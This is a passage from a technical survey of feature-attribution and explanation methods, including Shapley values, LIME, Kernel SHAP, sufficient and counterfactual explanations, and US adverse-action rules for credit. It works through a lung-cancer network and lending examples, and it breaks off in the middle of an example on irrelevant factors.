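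Chen and colleagues illustrate the data side with a search for genes that affect how a cancer responds to a drug, where a biologist doesn't much care which model was fitted. They combined real measurements of gene activity from leukaemia patients with a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They then fitted a lasso, a type of regression that tends to keep a few genes from a group whose activity rises and falls together and drop the others. Conditional draws also gave credit to the dropped genes, and the resulting ranking recovered more of the true 40.

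The researchers also fitted an elastic net, a regression that automatically spreads its weight across correlated genes, and explained it with independent draws. This worked about as well as the conditional method and took seconds, while the preparatory calculation for the conditional method took six hours. So even in the case that most favors the conditional method, it may be better to change the model than the explanation.

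The main objection to conditional draws is that they can assign importance to factors the model doesn't use. Chen and colleagues used a health survey of 25,535 people to train a linear model that predicted death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index. Independent draws correctly assigned body mass index zero importance, but conditional draws assigned it some and reduced the importance of the other factors, because it is correlated with them.

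If a model ignores a factor and we know all the others, removing that factor doesn't change the prediction, so it gets no credit. But it can get credit when several factors are missing at once, as they are in Shapley calculations. Suppose that the Cancer network uses only the first of the clerk's two entries. Someone who knows only the second entry can still infer the first, so the expected prediction rises from 1.16% to 5.0%, and the second entry gets credit for the rise even though the network doesn't use it.

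*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) calls this the "indirect influence" debate and notes that some researchers consider such credit an advantage. A lender could delete a protected characteristic from its model and still discriminate through correlated factors. Conditional draws would give the deleted characteristic credit, which would signal possible discrimination. Chen and colleagues also mention this use, but add that a simple check of the correlations can find these factors too.

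When the factors are independent, the two methods give the same result. When they aren't, it helps to treat fields that determine each other as a single factor, as Sudjianto and Burakov do with the card fields. This prevents the worst impossible records, but it doesn't rule out implausible combinations across groups.

### The reasons for refusing a loan

In the United States, the law requires lenders to explain a refusal of credit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau publishes the rule in *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, part of Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act's ban on discrimination in lending. A lender has 30 days from a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must either state its specific reasons or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them. The reasons must be the principal ones, and saying that the applicant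 failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough.

The official interpretation, CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that the reasons must relate only to factors the system scored, and that the lender may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason. This favours explanations that are true to the model, since a conditional method could name a factor that the lender never scored. The interpretation sets no fixed number of reasons, but advises that more than four are unlikely to help. A lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short.

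The CFPB had also issued two circulars on lenders' use of complex models to refuse credit. In the later one, it told lenders that used AI not to rely on the checklist of reasons in its sample forms if those weren't the real reasons. The agency withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). Lenders must still give specific and accurate reasons, because the regulation and its official interpretation require them.

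Even a lender that follows all of this has to choose a comparison group, and Sudjianto and Burakov show how much can depend on that choice. Their simulated applicant has one late account, which is at least 90 days past due, and uses 53% of a $30,809 card limit. They compared the applicant with two sets of 50 people who had narrowly passed, each time using Shapley values to divide the difference in predicted log-odds of default among the groups of factors. The first set was a random sample of those who narrowly passed, and the second was the 50 whose records were most similar to the applicant's according to the model.

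| | Applicant | Random near-passers | Similar near-passers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of card limit used | 53% | 53% | 27% |
| Share with any late account | | 54% | 100% |
| Contribution of late payments | | +1.87 | +0.61 |
| Contribution of card limit and balance | | −0.07 | +1.14 |
| Total difference in log-odds | | 1.76 | 1.75 |

When the applicant is compared with the random group, late payments are the leading reason and card use counts slightly in the applicant's favour. Everyone in the similar group has also paid late, so in that comparison late payments explain much less of the difference and card use becomes the leading reason. The applicant and the model are the same in both columns. Both reasons are real, since the true conditional weights of evidence towards default in the simulation are 2.01 for late payments and 1.05 for the card information.

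Sudjianto and Burakov picked this applicant because the shift was unusually large, but switching from the random to the similar group changed the leading reason for 32% of all applicants refused in the simulation. Errors in the fitted model mattered less. With the comparison group held fixed, the fitted model and the true risk formula gave the same leading reason for 93% of them.

The same applicant's oldest account is more than 24 years old, yet the age of the credit file is the second-largest reason in the comparison with the random group, at +0.40, because the simulation has a built-in rule that a young file lowers the risk of heavy card users. A notice with two reasons would therefore cite late payments and length of credit history, and the applicant could not tell that the history was too long. Regulation B allows this, since its official interpretation requires the notice to give the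 actual reasons even when their connection to creditworthiness may not be clear to the applicant. It gives "age of automobile" as an example.

The interpretation also lets a lender look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below either the average of people at or slightly above the passing score or the average of all applicants. Any other method is acceptable if its results are "substantially similar" to either of these. The random group is close to the first option. A lender that used only the most similar near-passers would have to show that its results were substantially similar, which would be difficult if the leading reason changed for a third of the people it refused.

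## How is credit shared among factors that act together?

When we removed the breathless smoker's findings one at a time, the drops summed to 43 percentage points, although the findings together had raised the probability of cancer by only 23. If we reveal the findings one after another, the changes sum to 23, but the change credited to each finding depends on the order. A factor's *Shapley value* is the average change it makes to the prediction over every possible order. Lloyd Shapley introduced the value in the early 1950s as a fair way to divide what the players of a cooperative game earn together. In an explanation, the factors correspond to the players, and the change in the prediction corresponds to their joint earnings.

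### Averaging over every order

The calculation needs the network's probability for every combination of known findings:

| Known findings | Probability of cancer |
|---|---|
| None | 1.16% |
| Smoking | 3.2% |
| Positive X-ray | 5.0% |
| Breathlessness | 2.5% |
| Smoking and X-ray | 12.9% |
| Smoking and breathlessness | 6.7% |
| X-ray and breathlessness | 10.3% |
| All three | 24.4% |

Three findings can come in six orders. In each order, a finding's share is the probability just after the doctor learns of it minus the probability just before, in percentage points:

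| Order | Smoking | X-ray | Breathlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking, X-ray, breathlessness | 2.0 | 9.7 | 11.4 |
| Smoking, breathlessness, X-ray | 2.0 | 17.7 | 3.5 |
| X-ray, smoking, breathlessness | 7.9 | 3.9 | 11.4 |
| X-ray, breathlessness, smoking | 14.1 | 3.9 | 5.3 |
| Breathlessness, smoking, X-ray | 4.2 | 17.7 | 1.3 |
| Breathlessness, X-ray, smoking | 14.1 | 7.8 | 1.3 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 7.4 | 10.1 | 5.7 |

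The three averages sum to 23.2 points, which is the whole rise from 1.16% to 24.4%.

With more factors, it is easier to sum over subsets than over orders. Let v(S) be the prediction when only the factors in the set S are known. The Shapley value of factor i among n factors is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of factors in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the factors in S come before i. For three findings, it is 1/3 when i comes first, 1/3 when i comes last, and 1/6 for each of the two sets that put i in the middle.

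Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, derive the same formula differently. They calculate what each group of factors adds beyond the contributions of its smaller subgroups, then divide that amount equally among the group's members. For the patient, the findings on their own contribute 2.0, 3.9 and 1.3 points, or 7.2 in total. The pairs add 12.0 points and the trio another 4.0. More than two thirds of the rise therefore comes from findings acting together, and dividing that part equally is a convention.

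### What the axioms settle

Shapley proved that only one way of dividing the total satisfies these four requirements:

- *Efficiency*: the values sum to the whole difference between the prediction and the starting point.
- *Symmetry*: two factors that add the same amount to every set of other factors get the same value.
- *Dummy*: a factor that adds nothing to any set gets zero.
- *Additivity*: if we add two games together, each factor's value in the combined game is the sum of its values in the two.

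Additivity is probably the hardest to see as fair, but it is convenient. A random forest averages the outputs of many decision trees, so its explanation is the average of the trees' explanations.

Removing one factor at a time gives no credit to either of two factors when each is enough alone. Together, the requirements prevent this failure. In Štrumbelj and Kononenko's example, "1 OR 1", removing either value leaves the answer unchanged, so both get zero credit. Someone who knows neither value, and thinks 0 and 1 equally likely for each, expects the answer to be 1 with probability 3/4. Learning that one value is 1 raises this probability to 1, and learning the other then adds nothing. The two values share the increase of 1/4 equally, so each has a Shapley value of 1/8.

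Averaging also corrects conditional weights of evidence when factors are informative only together. In the earlier lending example, the risk of default depended on whether two facts matched. Each fact had a conditional weight of 0.54, so the two weights added up to twice the true total of 0.54. With Shapley values, each fact gets 0.27.

Because duplicates share credit equally, entering a factor twice can lower its rank. Suppose the clerk enters the patient's X-ray twice and the network correctly ignores the second copy once it has the first. On the log-odds scale, each copy then gets half of 1.50, or 0.75. Breathlessness gets 0.77, so the X-ray, the strongest finding, drops from first place to the bottom of the list. Treating the two entries as one factor prevents this.

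The requirements also leave v itself open, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out. Somebody still has to choose the reference distribution that stands in for missing factors, and the scale on which to measure the prediction. Two analysts can therefore both report correct Shapley values for the same patient and disagree. (*Logic-Based Explainability* (2024) goes further and argues that the scores can lead decision-makers into error.)

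### From sampling to LIME and SHAP

The earlier version of Štrumbelj and Kononenko's method retrained the classifier for every subset of factors. Their 2010 version needs only the original classifier and works by sampling:

1. Choose a random order of the factors and a random record.
2. Build a mixed record, with the case's own values for factor i and everything before it in the order, and the random record's values for the rest.
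3. Make a copy in which factor i also takes the random record's value.
4. Subtract the prediction for the copy from the prediction for the mixed record, and average this difference over many repetitions.

On small artificial datasets, about 1,000 repetitions per factor gave a reasonably low error. Estimating 99% of the contributions to within 0.01 could take about 65,000 repetitions per factor in the worst case, however many factors there are.

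*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) presents LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, which is based on the idea that a model too complicated to describe as a whole may still be nearly linear around a single case. The method switches off random parts of the case, such as words in a text or patches of an image, and records the model's prediction for each variant. It then fits a linear model to these predictions, giving more weight to variants closer to the original. A variant z at distance D(x, z) from the case x gets the weight exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²), where σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The explanation consists of the linear model's coefficients, and the user limits their number to keep the list readable.

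In one example, a classifier separated Christian from atheist newsgroup posts with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME showed that for one post it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either belief. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. LIME took under three seconds on a laptop to explain one prediction of a random forest with 1,000 trees, but around ten minutes for an image network.

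LIME's coefficients depend on the distance and σ, which the user chooses by judgment. The coefficients also need not sum to the change in the prediction. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) addressed both weaknesses with SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). According to *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), Lundberg and Lee began SHAP as an extension of the method of Štrumbelj and colleagues.

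"A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions" shows that LIME and several other methods all explain a prediction as a starting value plus one number for each factor present. It then sets three conditions for these numbers. *Local accuracy* is another name for efficiency. *Missingness* means that an absent factor gets zero. *Consistency* means that if we change a model so that a factor adds at least as much in every context as before, the factor's value must not fall. Once the value function v is fixed, only Shapley values meet all three conditions.

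LIME's regression can therefore return Shapley values if it uses the right weights. For a variant that keeps s of n factors, the weight is

(n − 1) / [ C(n, s) × s × (n − s) ],

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s factors from n. This *Shapley kernel* is infinite when s is 0 or n, which forces the fitted line to match the prediction exactly when nothing is known and when everything is known. Lundberg and Lee call the resulting method Kernel SHAP.

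The effect is easy to see by fitting a line to the patient's eight probabilities. The first row uses LIME's formula, with σ set so that the weight halves for each missing finding:

| Weights | Smoking | X-ray | Breathlessness | Fitted value, nothing known | Fitted value, all known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME's formula | 9.2 | 12.2 | 7.2 | −6.5% | 22.0% |
| Shapley kernel | 7.4 | 10.1 | 5.7 | 1.2% | 24.4% |

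LIME's contributions sum to 28.5 points, more than the actual rise, and its line starts from an impossible negative probability. These flaws matter less if the reader only wants to know how the model behaves near this patient. The Shapley kernel doesn't focus on variants close to the patient, because it gives a variant with only one factor left the same weight as a variant with only one factor missing. Kernel SHAP therefore measures something somewhat different from LIME and isn't simply an improved version of it.

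### What the values cost

Calculating Shapley values exactly from the formula requires v for all 2ⁿ subsets, and each v is itself an average over the possible values of the missing factors. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2020) proves that when missing values are drawn independently, computing Shapley values is essentially as hard as computing the model's average prediction. This gives a shortcut for models whose average prediction is easy to compute.

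That average is easy to compute for linear regression, where we just insert each factor's mean. It is also easy for a decision tree, where we multiply each leaf's prediction by the chance of reaching it and add up the results, and therefore for random forests and other sums of trees. For logistic regression, naive Bayes and neural networks with S-shaped units, computing it is *#P-hard* if the output is a probability. This means it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to certain puzzles, and nobody knows an algorithm whose running time stays manageable as the number of factors grows.

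Computing the shares of credit is even harder with conditional draws. It is NP-hard when the data follow a naive Bayes distribution, even if the model just returns the value of one factor. Van den Broeck and colleagues also showed that TreeSHAP, a published fast algorithm for decision trees, could not be exact for the conditional values it was meant to compute. This may matter less in practice, since TreeSHAP and Kernel SHAP typically use independent draws (Marzouk and Bassan, 2025, *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*).

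These results concern the worst case as the number of factors grows, but three findings require only eight probabilities. For larger models, Kernel SHAP samples subsets instead of listing them all, and its estimates converge to the exact values as the sample grows, as *Shapley Values* (2025) explains. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) derives how many samples are enough. Up to constant factors, the number for n factors grows like n log⁴ n for Kernel SHAP and n log² n for LeverageSHAP, a variant that samples subsets differently. With 100 factors, log⁴ n is about 450 and log² n is about 21, so the choice of sampling scheme could matter a good deal.

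For naive Bayes, explaining the log-odds instead of the probability removes the difficulty. *An Efficient Shapley Value Computation for the Naive Bayes Classifier* (Lemaire, Clérot and Boullé, 2023) derives an exact formula for the Shapley values of the log-odds, and the computation grows only linearly with the number of factors. Kernel SHAP took 12 seconds to explain one record in a credit dataset with 15 factors, using all 690 records as its reference. The formula took under 10 seconds to explain all 48,842 records of a larger dataset.

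### Probability or log-odds

Whether factors act together also depends on the scale. On the probability scale, 16 of the patient's 23.2 points come from combinations of findings. On the log-odds scale, where v(S) is the log-odds of the network's answer, each finding adds the same amount whatever the order, so its Shapley value equals its weight of evidence. The order does matter for a smoker in high pollution, and averaging the two orders gives 0.80 to smoking and 0.70 to pollution.

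Large differences in evidence also produce only small differences in probability when the probability is near 0 or 1. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), an audit of decision models, gives the example of two overlapping cues that support the same answer. Removing one cuts the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8, but the probability falls only from 98.9% to 94.3%. An explanation in percentage points would make the cue look minor, although removing it makes the other answer about five times as likely.

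A summary can still be poor when it uses log-odds. The same audit checked how well a sum of separate contributions could reproduce a model's predictions when various parts of the input were missing. For a typical case in one dataset, the sum accounted for 3% of the variation in probability and 33% of the variation in log-odds. Both figures are low, but they don't show how much better log-odds are because they describe different targets. Shapley values always sum to the right total, which can make it hard to notice how poorly they describe predictions made with only part of the input.

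The choice of scale probably depends on the reader. Someone deciding whether 24.4% justifies a biopsy may prefer points of probability, while log-odds are better for comparing the strength of findings across patients with different starting risks.

Anyone who chooses log-odds must also decide whether to average before or after converting probabilities to log-odds. Sudjianto and Burakov prove that the two procedures generally give different explanations. If we average the probabilities over the missing factors and then convert, the Shapley values are the weights of evidence averaged over all orders of adding the factors. This requires the model's probabilities to be correct and the missing values to be drawn conditional on the known ones. If we average the log-odds instead, as when we apply SHAP to a model's log-odds output, the Shapley values are generally no longer averaged weights of evidence.

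In Sudjianto and Burakov's earlier example, applicants had log-odds of 0 or 4. Averaging their probabilities gave log-odds of 1.05, while averaging their log-odds gave 2. For an applicant with log-odds of 4, the last factor revealed therefore adds 2.95 when probabilities are averaged and 2.00 when log-odds are averaged.

### The fixed shift in naive Bayes

For naive Bayes, the difference between these two kinds of explanation has a simple form. Lemaire and Clérot (2026), in *From Log-Odds to Shapley Values*, study a weighted version of the classifier, which multiplies each factor's log-ratio by a weight w. Averaging log-odds over independent draws gives factor m the Shapley value

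φₘ = wₘ × [ log-ratio for this case − average log-ratio in the population ].

The value is the factor's usual log-odds contribution minus an amount that is the same for everyone. With pollution unknown, the Cancer network is a naive Bayes classifier with all weights equal to 1, so we can calculate the shift (the figures are rounded):

| Finding | Log-odds contribution | Population average | Shapley value |
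|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking | 1.03 | −0.67 | 1.70 |
| Positive X-ray | 1.50 | −1.33 | 2.84 |
| Breathlessness | 0.77 | −0.25 | 1.02 |
| Negative X-ray | −2.08 | −1.33 | −0.75 |

The patient's Shapley values sum to 5.56 instead of 3.31 because the explanation starts from the population's average log-odds, −6.69, which is lower than the log-odds of the base rate. This starting point corresponds to a probability of 0.12%. The explanation doesn't show the base rate, 1.16%, so a reader who mistakes the starting point for the base rate will be wrong by a factor of nine.

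The shift is the same for everyone, so it cancels when we compare two people. A positive film differs from a negative one by about 3.6 in both columns. Lemaire and Clérot use this to show that the two kinds of explanation give exactly the same distances between cases, which is useful for finding patients whose factors affect the model's prediction in similar ways.

The shift can change the ranking of factors within a single explanation. For a breathless smoker with a *negative* X-ray, the X-ray makes the largest contribution by weight of evidence, at 2.08 against cancer. By Shapley value its contribution is the smallest, at 0.75, because Shapley values compare the patient with the average person, and 79% of the population also has a negative X-ray. Both numbers are correct, but a doctor who saw only the Shapley values could easily underrate the X-ray.

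Lemaire and colleagues compared the two rankings on ten datasets in 2023 and found good agreement, with average rank correlations between 0.82 and 1.00. They appear to have ranked signed values, in which case the two rankings for this patient would agree perfectly by their measure. Their derivation also defines missing values as draws given the known factors but then uses the population frequencies, so the formula is exact only for independent draws.

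### More than two outcomes

A model may have to divide its probability among several classes, such as diseases. The usual practice is to give each factor a separate Shapley value for each class, as *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis* (2026) describes. Noé, Perelló-Nieto and colleagues object in *Explaining a probabilistic prediction on the simplex with Shapley compositions* (2024) that this ignores the link between the classes, whose probabilities must sum to one.

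Suppose a model starts with equal probabilities for cancer, infection and scarring, and ends at 80%, 10% and 10% after two factors that contribute equally. If we explain the log-odds of each class separately, the probabilities after one factor are 58.6%, 19.1% and 19.1%. These sum to only 96.7%, so they aren't a probability distribution.

A *Shapley composition* avoids this by treating each contribution as a set of multipliers, one per class. We multiply the current probabilities by these and rescale the results to sum to one, as in a Bayesian update. In the example, each factor multiplies the odds of cancer against each of the other two diseases by 2.83, so the probabilities at the halfway point are 58.6%, 20.7% and 20.7%. A factor's composition is the geometric mean of its multipliers over all orders, rescaled in the same way. Noé and colleagues prove that this is the only explanation with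 the multi-class versions of efficiency, symmetry and additivity.

The method can also draw the contributions as arrows. For three classes, the two coordinates are

(1/√2) log(p₁/p₂) and √(2/3) log(√(p₁p₂)/p₃),

so the horizontal axis compares the first two classes with each other and the vertical axis compares both with the third. The arrows lead from the starting distribution to the prediction. The length of an arrow shows how strong a factor is, and its direction shows which classes the factor favours.

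The researchers tried this on a classifier that identifies iris species from four measurements. For one *versicolor* flower, petal width and petal length had the longest arrows, at 1.27 and 1.02, compared with 0.36 and 0.28 for the sepal measurements. The arrow for petal length was almost perpendicular to the direction for *virginica*, so petal length counted neither for nor against that species. This pattern is harder to see in separate charts for each species.

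With four classes the picture is three-dimensional, and with more than four the user must choose which groups of classes to compare. Noé and colleagues offer their experiments only as illustrations, and their estimation algorithm assumes independent factors. Their compositions average log-ratios instead of probabilities. With two classes, they would therefore give 2 in Sudjianto and Burakov's example, where the evidence is 1.05.

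## Which factors are enough to hold a decision, and which would overturn it?

A doctor who refers patients at a cancer risk of 10% or more would refer the breathless smoker, whose risk is 24.4%. Weights of evidence and Shapley values describe how far each finding moved that risk, but the doctor may want to know whether two of the three findings would have been enough for the referral, and which finding would have to be different for the doctor to send the patient home.

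### Sets that guarantee the decision

The sufficient sets described so far are *strict* because every case that matches the patient on the factors in the set gets the same decision. All the factors together are always sufficient, so the useful sets are the *minimal* ones, which stop being sufficient if we drop any factor. Logicians call these minimal sets abductive explanations.

*Logic-Based Explainability* describes a simple way to find one. We start with every factor fixed and free them one at a time. If some combination of values for the freed factors would change the decision, we fix the factor we just freed again. Suppose the referral threshold is 3%. Without breathlessness the patient's risk is still 6.9%, so breathlessness can stay free. Freeing either smoking or the X-ray as well could take the risk below 1%, so both stay fixed. At a 2% threshold, the result depends on which factor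 we free first. If we start with breathlessness, smoking and the X-ray stay fixed, but if we start with smoking, the X-ray and breathlessness do.

*On Computing Relevant Features for Explaining NBCs* (Izza and Marques-Silva) builds on a faster method for naive Bayes. The patient's log-odds are −1.13 and a 3% threshold lies at −3.48, which leaves a margin of 2.34. Reversing the X-ray finding would lower the log-odds by 3.58, smoking by 2.43 and breathlessness by 1.47. Findings can vary without changing the decision if their reductions sum to less than the margin, so here the doctor can leave out only breathlessness. At a 10% threshold the margin is only 1.07, and the doctor needs all three findings. The method only has to sort the factors by the size of their reductions, so it is fast even with thousands of them.

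Strict sets can be too long to read, and they must hold even for records that never occur. When the clerk enters the X-ray twice and naive Bayes returns 59%, changing the second copy to negative would lower the prediction to 3.9%. With a 10% threshold, every strict sufficient set must therefore include both copies, although no real patient has copies that disagree. One remedy in *Logic-Based Explainability* is to learn which combinations are possible and check only those.

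### Sets that probably hold the decision

A probabilistic sufficient set has to hold the decision only with probability at least δ, such as 95%, when we draw the remaining factors at random. This can make an explanation much shorter. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel, 2025) gives an example with 1,000 yes-or-no factors. The first is worth 1,000 points, the others are worth one point each, and the model answers "yes" at 1,250 points or more. For a case with every factor present, a strict sufficient set needs the first factor and any 250 others. The first factor alone holds the decision with probability above 0.999999, because about half of the other 999 will be present by chance, well above the 250 needed.

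*Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations* (Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck, 2021) compares two measures of how good a set S of factors is. Let f be the predicted probability, τ the threshold, and M the factors outside S, drawn from their distribution given the values in S.

- The *expected prediction* is the average of f over the possible values of M.
- The *same-decision probability* is the chance that f ends up on the same side of τ as the actual prediction once M is revealed.

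In the Cancer network, the expected prediction is simply the probability the network returns when the other fields are blank. The same-decision probability also depends on the threshold:

| Findings kept | Expected prediction | Referral stands at 10% | Referral stands at 3% | Referral stands at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking and X-ray | 12.9% | 0.35 | 1 | 1 |
| X-ray and breathlessness | 10.3% | 0.35 | 0.35 | 1 |
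| Smoking and breathlessness | 6.7% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| X-ray only | 5.0% | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.53 |

Smoking and the X-ray put the patient at 12.9%, above the 10% threshold, so a doctor who knew only these two findings would refer. But only 35% of smokers with a positive X-ray are short of breath. Their risk is 24.4%, while the other 65% are at 6.9% and fall below the threshold. The average of the two groups is 12.9%, a risk that no patient has once the doctor has asked about breathlessness. A same-decision probability of 0.35 tells the doctor that the question is worth asking. (MAP-independence, a related idea for Bayesian networks, concerns whether revealing a variable could change the most probable answer.)

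For a smoker with a positive X-ray who is *not* breathless, the correct decision at a 10% threshold is no referral. Fixing smoking and the X-ray holds that decision with probability 0.65, even though the expected prediction given those two findings is above the threshold. With no findings fixed, the probability would be 0.98, since only 2.3% of the population has all three findings. Adding true facts about a patient to a set can therefore make it less likely to hold the decision, which cannot happen with strict sufficiency.

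Wang and colleagues prefer the expected prediction. Their first reason is that the same-decision probability treats a risk just above the threshold the same as a risk of 99%, while doctors care about the difference. The second is that the expected prediction is often much easier to compute. It also gives a lower limit for the other measure. If U is the highest prediction still possible with S fixed, predictions below the threshold contribute less than τ to the average and the rest at most U, so

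same-decision probability > (expected prediction − τ) / (U − τ).

For smoking and the X-ray at 10%, the limit is 2.9 / 14.4, or about 0.21, while the true value is 0.35. At 3% the limit is 0.47, even though the pair guarantees the referral. A high limit is therefore reassuring, but a low one doesn't show that the factors are too weak to hold the decision.

### Circuits and the search for a small set

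Both measures require the distribution of the missing factors given the known ones. Wang and colleagues learn it from data as a *probabilistic circuit*, which builds a distribution over many factors out of simple distributions over single ones. The circuit multiplies the probabilities of independent parts and takes weighted averages of alternatives. With pollution unknown, the Cancer network is a small circuit with two alternatives, cancer and no cancer. To find the probability that a person smokes and has a positive X-ray, we put 1 in place of the breathlessness term:

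0.0116 × 0.825 × 0.90 × 1 + 0.9884 × 0.294 × 0.20 × 1 = 0.0086 + 0.0581 = 0.0667.

The expected prediction is the first part divided by the total, or 12.9%. Computing it takes one pass through the circuit, however many factors are missing, and similar calculations work when the classifier is a decision tree or a sum of trees. But computing the same-decision probability exactly is NP-hard, even when the classifier and the distribution are both naive Bayes, so Wang and colleagues estimate it by sampling from the circuit.

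Their search looks for the set of at most k factors with the highest expected prediction:

1. Start with the empty set.
2. Extend each set kept so far by one factor, in every possible way.
3. Keep the b sets with the highest expected predictions, and prefer the more common combination of values if there is a tie.
4. Repeat until the sets have k factors, then return the best set found.

For the breathless smoker with b = 1, the search picks the X-ray first and then adds smoking. If k is 2, it stops there, even though that pair holds a referral at 10% only about a third of the time. The procedure returns the best set of the permitted size even when no set of that size is good, so the user has to check the guarantee.

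Wang and colleagues tested the method on images of handwritten 3s and 5s against Anchors, a tool from the developers of LIME that looks for rules that hold a prediction with a chosen probability. They set that probability to 95%, but the Anchors explanations held the decision only 66% of the time on average under the circuit's distribution. Their own sets reached 86% at the same size and 99% with ten pixels. The comparison somewhat favours their method, because they used the same distribution to choose its pixels and to score them, while Anchors samples its variants differently. On census records with 11 factors, Anchors reached 98% with about two factors and the new method 97%. Strict sufficient sets needed 4.3 factors on average for the same records.

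### How hard small sets are to find

The path a decision tree takes to an answer can include many unnecessary factors, even though trees are considered easy to interpret. Finding one minimal strict set for a tree is fast, but finding the *smallest* is NP-hard. With a probabilistic guarantee, even finding a minimal set is hard, and so is finding a set close to the smallest size. Dropping factors one at a time then no longer works reliably, because a set can fail the test while a smaller set inside it passes, as with the smoker who is not breathless.

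The problem is easier for linear models. Subercaseaux and colleagues observe that a refused loan applicant who asks for a 95% guarantee would hardly mind getting 94.9997%, and that such a small change can greatly shorten the explanation. They therefore let the guarantee vary by a small ε around δ. Their algorithm picks a random target from that range and ranks the factors by how strongly they support the decision. It then finds how many of the top factors are needed by binary search, estimating each probability from random samples. Because the target is random, a true probability is unlikely to be so close to it that sampling can't tell them apart. For d factors and a permitted failure rate γ, the running time grows roughly like d / (ε²γ²).

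In one small example, a model has the weights 5, 1, −3, 2 and −1 and answers "yes" if the weighted sum is at least 5. For the case (1, 0, 0, 1, 1), the answer stays "yes" with probability 1/4 when no factor is fixed. Fixing the first factor raises this to 1/2, also fixing the third raises it to 7/8, and also fixing the fourth makes "yes" certain.

The proof assumes that the missing factors are independent and that each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. For the breathless smoker, smoking and the X-ray would then hold a referral at 10% with probability 0.50 instead of 0.35. The error could be much larger when fields are strongly related, as in most loan records, so a "95%" guarantee may not hold for 95% of real applicants.

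Izza and Marques-Silva make a similar assumption for naive Bayes. They begin with a strict set and drop factors as long as the guarantee holds. They count the combinations that keep the decision by rounding the model's log-probabilities to three decimals and filling in a table of partial sums. In their example, a model predicts from five facts whether someone likes a radio station. Three of the facts guarantee the answer, and two of the facts keep it in 87.5% of the combinations.

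With a 95% guarantee and a target of at most seven factors, the average set for mushroom records shrank from 10.7 factors to 5.1 and held the prediction 96.5% of the time. For chess positions it shrank from 12.1 to 5.5, but 36% of the explanations still had more than seven factors. On six of the ten datasets, the strict sets already averaged fewer than seven factors, so there was little to gain. Each explanation took less than 1.3 seconds on average on every dataset.

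*Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Marques-Silva, 2026) reports that by 2022 logic solvers could find strict sets for some more complex models in practice, despite the theoretical difficulty. They could handle random forests and boosted trees, but not neural networks or general Bayesian networks. Newer methods for neural networks guarantee the decision only for inputs within a chosen distance of the case. This lets them use existing tools for checking a network's resistance to small changes, but it weakens what "sufficient" means.

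### The smallest change that overturns the decision

A refused applicant usually wants to know what would reverse the refusal more than what was enough for it. A *counterfactual explanation* gives a changed version of the case that gets a different decision, such as the same application with a higher income. The factors that change form an *overturning set*, which is minimal if changing only some of them could not reverse the decision. The set determines the change when its factors are yes-or-no findings, but for income the applicant also needs to know how much more would be enough.

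At a 10% threshold, each of the patient's three findings is an overturning set by itself. At 2%, the two minimal sets are the X-ray alone and the combination of smoking and breathlessness. The smallest set is not necessarily the most useful to change, although *Additive Models Explained* (2025) notes that people usually assume smaller sets are more meaningful. An applicant, for example, may find it easier to pay off two small debts than to double an income.

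*Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) also defines a probabilistic version, in which redrawing a set of factors has to change the prediction with at least a given probability. For the patient at 10%, smoking and the X-ray hold the referral with probability 0.35, so redrawing breathlessness overturns it with probability 0.65.

Strict sufficient sets and overturning sets determine each other in a similar way. At 2%:

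- The minimal sufficient sets are smoking with X-ray, and X-ray with breathlessness.
- The minimal overturning sets are the X-ray, and smoking with breathlessness.

Each overturning set shares at least one finding with each sufficient set. Otherwise, we could change all the findings in the overturning set while a sufficient set stayed fixed and held the decision. Conversely, if a set shares a finding with every minimal sufficient set, the findings outside it contain no sufficient set. Those findings can't guarantee the decision, so some change within the set will overturn it. The minimal overturning sets are therefore the smallest sets that include a finding from every minimal sufficient set, and the same holds with the roles reversed. Raymond Reiter developed the underlying mathematics in the 1980s for diagnosing faults in machines. Programs use it to find all the sets of one kind from all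 the sets of the other.

A factor therefore belongs to some minimal sufficient set exactly when it belongs to some minimal overturning set. Marques-Silva and colleagues call such a factor *relevant* to the prediction and any other factor *irrelevant*.

### Shapley values for irrelevant factors

Since 2023, this group has argued that Shapley values can mislead people because they can give a relevant factor zero and an irrelevant one a large score. The smallest example is in Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*. It has two factors, A and B, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The original outputs are 1, 1.5 and −0.5, which we can rescale to probabilities:

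| A | B | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 40% (the case to explain) |
| 1 | 0 | 40% |
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 0 | 0 | 10% |

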